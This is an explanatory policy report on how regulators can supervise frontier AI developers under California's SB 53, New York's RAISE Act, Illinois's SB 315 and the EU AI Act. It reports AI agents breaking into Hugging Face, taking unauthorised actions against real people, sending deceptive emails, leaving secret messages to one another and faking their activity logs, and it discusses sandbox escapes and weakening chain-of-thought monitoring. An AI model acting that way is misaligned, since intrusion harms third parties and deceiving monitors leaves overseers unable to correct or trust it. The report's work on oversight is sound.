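# How Regulators Can Supervise AI Companies' Testing and the Actions of AI Agents

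## Why regulators cannot see what AI companies test and run

A small number of companies, which lawmakers call frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to give the government some information about their models' risks. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. Under either approach, the company that built a model holds nearly all the information officials want about it, and runs the model for a good part of its working life before anyone else has access.

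### From training run to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights and adjust them over weeks or months, using thousands of specialised chips, so that the model gets better at predicting text. They then train it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and on tasks that a program can score (reinforcement learning). Outsiders normally see none of this. The EU is a partial exception because, according to the European Commission, a company must notify its AI Office without delay if a model will fall into the top risk class of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

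AI companies start testing a model before they finish training it. Staff measure whether it can help someone make a weapon, break into a computer or deceive the people supervising it, and sometimes they let outsiders run tests too. By May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing office, had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that these are voluntary. The review that the White House arranged with the leading companies in August 2026 is also voluntary, and under it a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials do not plan to publish the framework and that they wanted models as close to launch-ready as possible,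 not early versions. The government therefore sees a model only when its development is almost finished.

Outsiders see least during internal deployment, when a company uses a model in its own operations. Engineers may have a new model writing code and running experiments well before customers get it, and some models are never released to the general public. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, so a model that only employees use triggers no public report. Instead, the largest developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public has no right to read these summaries.

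Most people outside an AI company cannot test a model until it is released. Even then, they can test only the product, with its filters and interface, and the version that staff or selected customers use may have fewer guardrails.

All this mattered less when a model could only produce text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it the goal, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, sometimes for hours or days. An agent can therefore do damage outside the company while the company is still testing it. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran partly on a model that the public had never seen.

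### What a regulator is up against

AI companies keep test logs, training records and internal messages raising concerns on their own servers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public information, which seldom reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer grants deeper access, it does so through a private contract and has a large say over the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish.

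Publishing more would help only up to a point, because companies have good reason to withhold some details, such as how a model might assist with a biological weapon. Regulators also lack expertise and computing power. According to Hatheway, nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Even a regulator that obtained the whole archive would struggle to interpret it or rerun the tests.

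The company also has reasons to present its evidence favorably, which can mislead regulators even if nobody lies. The person who decides how hard to push the model in a test works for a firm that gains if the test goes smoothly. Brundage and colleagues describe groupthink and pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also expect the market to worsen the problem, since a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. That should deter fraud, but it probably does much less about a team that sincerely believes a lenient test is adequate.

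Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. Companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and users find new uses for both, so Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Findings can also mislead when the same model runs under different conditions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations in which it deliberately gave models internet access and switched off key safety filters. According to Nolan, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and sending deceptive emails. The institute's researchers still did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. An accurate report on the same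 models without internet access would have given little warning of these actions.

The law requires updates less often than that. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its safety framework (its written plan for finding and limiting severe risks) once a year. It must also publish a new report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, but its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial enough.

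### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four terms for checking an AI company that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. Verification confirms whether one specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Assessment covers work that involves either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can have confidence that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard.

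Suppose a company states that its model cannot leave its sandbox, a computing environment that should keep a model under test away from outside systems. Testers put the model in a copy of the sandbox, set it tasks that would be easier to finish from outside, and count the escapes. They see none in 500 runs. If each run carried a chance *p* of escape, independently of the others, the probability of 500 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)^500, which drops below 5 percent once *p* passes about 0.6 percent. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the escape rate is under 0.6 percent. That is a respectable result, but it does not show that the model cannot escape. At a rate just under 0.6 percent, a company that runs 100,000 agent sessions could see close to 600 escapes, assuming that real sessions resemble the test runs.

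Nobody can directly verify a claim that an AI system cannot do something, so a verifier has to break it into yes-or-no questions. Examples are whether the sandbox's network configuration leaves any route to the internet, whether the tested model is the same one the engineers use, and whether the 500 trials the company reported were all it ran, rather than the best 500 of 2,000.

An outside laboratory that spends two weeks on a mix of these tasks has carried out an assessment, a term that doesn't specify how thorough the work was. An auditor would also examine how the company manages the sandbox, including who can change the network rules, whether contractors use the same set-up, and what managers did about earlier warnings. The auditor would compare all of this with a written standard, such as the company's own safety framework. Auditors vary considerably in how much they take on the company's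 word, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels to express this.

These distinctions can determine whether anyone catches a problem. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan reports that an outside firm called Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, giving the model internet access, and that Irregular stressed this was not a sandbox escape. That is fair in a sense, because the model did not have to break out to reach the internet. But a company could claim that its model cannot leave its sandbox, support the claim with an honest evaluation of the model, and still have the model breach a third party's systems. Someone who verified the network configuration would have been much more likely to notice the problem than someone who evaluated only the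 model.

### Which companies the laws cover

A company has to answer to the state only if it meets certain thresholds, most of which are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used in training. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and adds duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two numbers.

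The EU's threshold is lower. Its guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The White House accord has no threshold. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies.

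| Regime | Who it covers | Threshold | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | 10^26 FLOP; "large" means revenue over $500 million | January 1, 2026 | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | January 1, 2027 | Binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Same as California | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Binding |
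| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market | About 10^23 FLOP; presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Binding |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | None | Signed September 29, 2026 | Voluntary |

Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's governor signed the final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed in July, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that several duties, including the audit requirement, do not take effect until 2028. In the engrossed version of the bill, the safety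 framework requirement also takes effect in 2028. For a year, European providers were subject to the duties but the Commission could not yet fine anyone, according to the timeline in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. The companies that signed the accord have since agreed to first milestones on December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism.

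A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The threshold also leaves regulators dependent on the developer, a problem supervision should fix, because the developer is usually the only party that knows how many operations a training run took. California's legislators seem to have recognized this, since from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

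Revenue is easier to check, but it only measures sales. A laboratory with billions from investors but almost no customers would count as a frontier developer, but not a large one. California would require it to produce a basic transparency report and incident reports, but not a safety framework.

### Models, uses or companies

The thresholds reflect a choice about what the state should regulate. Some people want rules for uses of AI, such as hiring or medical advice, so that developers can experiment freely. Others want rules for models, which put the burden on a few developers rather than on users. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) find serious problems with both approaches and argue for rules that apply to companies.

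They argue that use-based rules can be as onerous as any other kind. Each business that adopts AI has to bear compliance costs, which discourages adoption and so indirectly burdens development. Such rules may also miss risks specific to the most advanced systems, such as a model deceiving its developer during training, when it has no customers and no "use".

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper, so the bill would soon have covered far more than the most advanced models, and legislators added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a deeper problem, which is that the amount of computing used to train one model is a poor guide to what a whole AI system can do. A modern system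 may combine several models with a scaffold and use a great deal of computing power when it runs, and its abilities come from all of these together.

Under this proposal, a company's total annual spending on AI research, or on computing, would trigger the rules. This would cover roughly five to ten firms in the United States. Regulators would then examine each firm's conduct, including matters beyond the properties of any model, such as how it protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. Financial regulators have long worked this way because financial products change faster than statutes. The approach suits regulators who cannot see inside a company, because the company's duties apply during training and internal use, even before a model is released.

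The main objection is that a company's size may not match the danger its models pose. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability, as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, because they think capability bears more directly on risk than computing power or research spending does. Ball and Ramakrishnan are both among that paper's more than forty authors, though not every author endorsed every claim. Under the paper's proposal, auditors would examine the whole organisation, because even a model that never reaches a customer can cause harm. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to decide which companies the rules cover, and much less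 about what to inspect at those companies.

American states use both compute and revenue to decide which rules apply to a developer. The compute used to train a model brings its developer under the law, and the company's revenue then determines the extent of its duties. New York adopted this approach late. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how legislators replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The duties mostly concern the company, which must publish a plan, follow it and account for its internal use of its models.

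*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains SB 53 as a response to two risks: that legislating early locks in rules that do not work, and that harm occurs while legislators wait. California therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies the job of checking.

In practice, this means supervision happens in steps, each of which depends on the one before it. A company makes a claim, such as that it has a safety plan or that a model passed a test. It records what its models do and reports what goes wrong. Outside auditors or government inspectors compare the claim with the records, and the state acts on what they find. An auditor cannot check a claim against logs that the company never kept, and an attorney general will struggle to sue over a promise that nobody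 wrote down.

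## The safety plans and test reports companies must publish or file

State laws start by requiring companies to put their promises in writing. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators noted that large developers already did this voluntarily, but that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the law, called much of the industry's transparency performative and pointed to "systemic opacity in key areas", according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

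### The safety framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which lists ten topics the framework must cover. Four of them concern the decision to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews those judgments and safeguards before making the decision. It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

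"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A company can therefore leave bias, bad medical advice and most fraud out of its framework, but not theft by deception that a model could carry out on this scale without meaningful oversight.

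The remaining six topics are mostly about how the company runs itself. The company describes how it draws on national and international standards and industry best practice, how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how managers make sure staff follow the framework. It also explains when it will update the framework and how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the people or software overseeing it.

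None of this sets a minimum standard. The company has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so one that rarely hired outside testers could probably say so and still comply. The company must then follow whatever it wrote, which gives the law force but also rewards vagueness. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that completes more than half of a named set of hacking tasks until it has blocked a named list of requests, while a competitor promises "appropriate safeguards where warranted". An attorney general could show that the first developer had broken its promise, but would struggle to show that the competitor had.

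A company can also change its promise, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material modification with a justification. As the law is written, a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old one, and publish the change a few weeks later. Anyone who kept the old version could then compare the two, which is one good reason for regulators to archive each version.

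### The report at release and the summaries of internal use

The framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while each transparency report covers one. For smaller developers, the report contains only basic information: the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact the company.

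Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put these in a system card, the long technical document that companies often publish alongside a new model. The law does not require the underlying test questions, transcripts or scoring rules. Developers can also redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator can therefore ask for it later, but a reader has to trust the company's description.

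The summaries of internal use matter because they can reach California's Office of Emergency Services before a model is released, or even if it never is. But they cover only the assessments a developer has made, and this part of the law does not specify how often it must make them. How often depends mainly on the framework, which the developer writes. The developer can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the office in writing, without needing its agreement.

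On a six-month reporting schedule, the state could first hear about a model after the company had stopped using it. For example, an engineering team might start using a new model in January, give it access to the company's code in February and replace it with a stronger model in April.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois copied most of this, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes one core template shared by the three laws. A company can probably write a single framework for all of them, but it will need to account for differences in wording. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics, which gives New York better grounds than California to reject a framework that contains only generalities.

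New York also has to agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries. Illinois seems to require its agency's agreement too, but the provision is clumsily drafted and might be read another way.

A state may not know which companies it supervises, and the RAISE Act addresses this too. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's name, its offices and the people who answer official inquiries, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more. Developers must renew it at least every two years, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed. Illinois requires a similar filing, which companies must renew annually, according to Skadden. New York's office may also consider new reporting and publication rules, such as requiring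 companies to send it their frameworks directly, which could fill some gaps without new legislation.

Besides an outside audit, the text from the Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would let a researcher load reports from every company into one database. However, the section does not specify which fields to fill in. If one company reports the share of tasks a model completed and another reports only "below threshold", a computer can read both results but can't compare them.

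### The European version

The EU's regulator receives much more documentation from companies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies whose models pose systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which reduces the company's paperwork and uncertainty. The Code's objectives, however, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

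Signatories write a safety framework, as in California, but the Code controls its form more tightly. For the main risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what would count as worse. The company then describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It must also explain why the tiers keep risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or someone defeats the safeguards. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it commits not to proceed until it has fixed the problem.

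At least once a year, the company assesses whether the framework is still adequate and records any failures to follow it, with the reasons. The company gives the AI Office the unredacted framework, and each update, within five business days of approving it.

The second document is the Model Report, which the company normally submits to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. It contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with how the company ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities. It also describes how the company has used the model, including to build or oversee other models, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months, and sooner if something undermines its justification for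 releasing them.

Signatories also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did. But five samples may be too few to reveal scoring errors. If a scoring program wrongly marked 10 percent of the answers, the chance of finding at least one wrongly marked answer would be about 41 percent with five random samples (1 − 0.9^5) and over 99 percent with 50. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should whenever a release decision depends on one test.

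| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published; ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics, from 2028 | Unredacted to AI Office; measurable risk tiers |
| Report on each model | Published summaries | Published summaries | Published summaries, machine-readable | Full results and samples to AI Office |
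| Internal use | Summaries every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise | Every three months, or another schedule | Part of the framework and Model Report |

The European public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The full Model Report is due only around the time of release, and a company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. The Code requires signatories to assess risk throughout development, but they may never have to file a Model Report for a model they never place on the market.

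### Taking one claim apart

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, shows how much judgement these documents contain. It covers the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering or acting. People and software can monitor this text for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway. It treated Astra's alignment, meaning its underlying tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability.

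| Part of the claim | What OpenAI reported | What an outsider could check | What remains OpenAI's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No further loss of monitorability | Whether a later model is harder to monitor | Why the limit belongs there |
| Test | Monitoring of Astra's reasoning | The method, given access to the reasoning and the monitor | Which kinds of misbehaviour to look for |
| Result | Harder and less reliable to monitor | The measurements, by repeating the test | How large a decline is serious |
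| Safeguard | Astra's underlying alignment | Its behaviour in particular tests | Whether good behaviour in tests is enough to rely on |
| Decision | Release | That the release happened | Whether the remaining risk was acceptable |

The parts that an outsider can check are mostly in the middle of the table. With enough access, another laboratory could repeat the test and confirm the result, but it could not confirm that the threshold was in the right place. The threshold is the weakest part of this claim, because a promise to accept no *further* loss sets the limit at whatever level Astra reached. That limit may constrain OpenAI's next model, but it could not have stopped Astra. A limit that OpenAI had published before the test would have been much more informative.

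Judgement also affects numbers that look purely technical. Astra sometimes refused dangerous tasks during capability tests, and Martino Lena notes that OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks. If a model completes 35 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 25, counting refusals as successes gives a score of 60 percent. Counting them as failures gives 35 percent, and leaving them out gives 35 out of 75, or about 47 percent. If the company's threshold is 50 percent, only OpenAI's method puts the model over it.

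OpenAI's choice is cautious because it risks overstating the model's abilities rather than missing a danger. But a competitor could make the opposite choice and publish a much more reassuring score for an identical model. A reader with all three counts could easily recalculate the score, but SB 53 requires only a summary of the results, so a single percentage might satisfy it.

### How a safety case would help

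A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is meant to explain why test results justify a release, which even a full set of results does not do on its own.

OpenAI's main claim about Astra might be that the model is safe enough for public release even though its reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI would have to break this into smaller claims and support each one. It might argue that Astra rarely pursues harmful aims in the situations where customers will use it, that other forms of monitoring would catch most of the remaining misbehaviour, and that the company would restrict the model if certain warning signs appeared. It would also need to argue that its evidence that Astra is well aligned does not depend on reading the chain of thought.

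That last step looks like the hardest. If OpenAI trusts Astra partly because monitors found nothing alarming in its reasoning, then weaker monitoring also weakens the evidence for the main safeguard. A list of tests and safeguards can hide this kind of dependence because each item looks sound on its own. In a safety case, the company has to explain how the items support one another, so critics can challenge a particular step.

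None of the three state laws requires a safety case by name. The Model Report comes closest to one. In it, signatories must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how they decided to proceed. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report. State law does not require frameworks or transparency reports to include such conditions.

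A safety case would still let the company make the most important choice, which is what "safe enough" means, because the company writes the main claim. Officials might also trust a neat argument more than the evidence justifies, especially if they lack the staff to test the argument's weakest step.

### Who decides what is safe enough

Letting companies write their own standards makes the most sense when nobody yet knows the right method. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that SB 53 should generate evidence for later policy, and they expect it to be a first step. If each developer has to publish its approach, regulators can see which approaches work before making any compulsory. For example, if California had required every company in 2025 to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, it might now be stuck with a safeguard that OpenAI has reported is becoming less reliable. The EU Code also leaves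 room for methods to change, because companies can use alternatives that achieve equal or better safety.

Martino Lena objects that this leaves the AI Office enforcing definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Some of these decisions are about values, so better science alone will not settle them, and extra experts help little if they judge the company by its own standard. The Code's glossary partly supports this objection by defining "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models. Companies can therefore collectively raise that standard or leave it low.

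Outside testing can also be left to the company's discretion. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and that days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but the public should not have to rely on a company making the right choice.

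This objection seems only partly right. A developer's engineers probably do know best how to get a model to show its full hacking ability, but they have no special expertise in how much risk of a catastrophic cyberattack everyone else should accept. The immaturity of testing is a good reason to let companies choose their methods for now, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Still, a government cannot enforce a limit on a risk that nobody can measure well, so a rule allowing at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would have little effect.

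Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy instead of fixed standards. The AI Office would list the points in a model's life where companies must make a value judgment, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Each company would then record its choice at each point and the principles behind it. One entry might cover how the company scored refusals, and another why it stopped testing when it did. The Office could then see which companies consistently chose differently from the rest and ask them to explain why. Officials could start with choices that companies have already published, including those in the Astra card.

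This would take little effort and would immediately make the dispute over refusals visible, but it would not require anyone to choose well. A company could record that it stopped testing because of its launch date and still comply fully with the taxonomy. The proposal depends on regulators, customers or journalists reading the entries and giving companies a reason to avoid bad answers.

People outside a company can also set the standard for judging its safety documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each of the 780 resulting judgements comes with quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements, so a company that disagrees with a score can see why it received it. The grades measure what companies have promised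 on paper, not what their staff do, and the weights reflect a judgement about what matters. AI developers also lack the decades of operating data that nuclear engineers have.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. A regulator could use such a comparison to find practices that several developers have shown to be feasible, and require the others to adopt them.

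Governments could go further by setting the standards themselves. Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic because the technology changes quickly, but a government can standardise the evidence companies provide before setting a required level of safety. It could require every company to publish separate counts of completed, failed and refused tasks, or to register its threshold before testing begins. The Code already does a little of this with its measurable tiers and random samples.

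Officials would have to keep such rules current. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance in between. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and said it needed to change how it recruits so it could compete for staff with the companies it supervises.

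## Reporting incidents to the government

Frontier developers must tell the government when a model causes serious trouble, but only if the event meets the legal definition of an incident. In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems. California's definition apparently covered none of those cases.

### From detection to publication

A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and AI companies have missed some large ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed that September, describes agents hacking other companies "in some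 instances undetected for months".

Once a company knows about an event, it has to judge whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, which SB 53 calls a "critical safety incident". The company makes this first judgement alone, and if it decides that the event does not qualify, it does not have to tell anyone that it considered the question.

Under SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, a company must report a qualifying incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must report it within 24 hours to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police.

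The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers file it through a confidential portal that members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require a report but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep.

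The office then has to decide which reports need attention first. SB 53 requires it to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review the public's, so Hugging Face could have filed a report as the victim, but the office would not have had to review it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider this triage one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The office could reasonably start with incidents that are still going on, then turn to those where other developers may have the same weakness.

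The office or the Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public sees very little of them. The office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

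### Definitions and deadlines

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| California SB 53, emergencies | Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
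| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including cyberattacks and the loss of its weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

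The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for the companies that sign it. The Code also applies when a company only has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 doesn't require updates or a final report.

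California's 24-hour deadline for reporting emergencies could start too late to prevent them. It applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that someone has already come to harm. Suppose an agent gets into a hospital's network and could switch off equipment within the hour. Until the agent injures a patient, SB 53 would require the company to warn anyone only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a particular way.

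### The Hugging Face breach under California's definition

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach would have to match only one of them to require a report.

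One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. Hugging Face stores models for many organisations, but it said the agents reached only five datasets belonging to customers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No injury has been reported. The injury requirement is strange, because a company whose best model was copied in full by thieves would not have to report the theft under this heading until somebody was hurt.

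Another kind of incident is harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk. The agents' behaviour fits well, since unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control both count, but the harm was far below the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It's hard to see how a risk of that size materialized in a break-in that exposed five datasets, though a lawyer might argue that any harm counts once such a risk starts to materialize.

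SB 53 also covers incidents in which loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's later lawsuit against OpenAI, describes the breach as a loss of control, but again, nobody seems to have been injured.

Deception, the last kind of incident, is the only one that requires no injury or damage. The model must deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation the developer designed to bring out this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

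The breach comes much closer to qualifying here. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log looks like deceiving whoever monitors it. The statute's exception covers tests meant to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and KQED notes that they "were not told to leave the building". The exception therefore does not cover this evaluation, although KQED writes that the law expressly excludes it.

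The remaining question is whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and officials could reasonably disagree about that. Hundreds of agents cooperated to attack an outside company, which seems to be evidence that it did. But the attack did limited damage, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' usual safety filters.

Snow also spoke before METR's findings came out in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable. The state's answer looks right for the three kinds of incident that require harm, but doubtful for the kind that involves deception.

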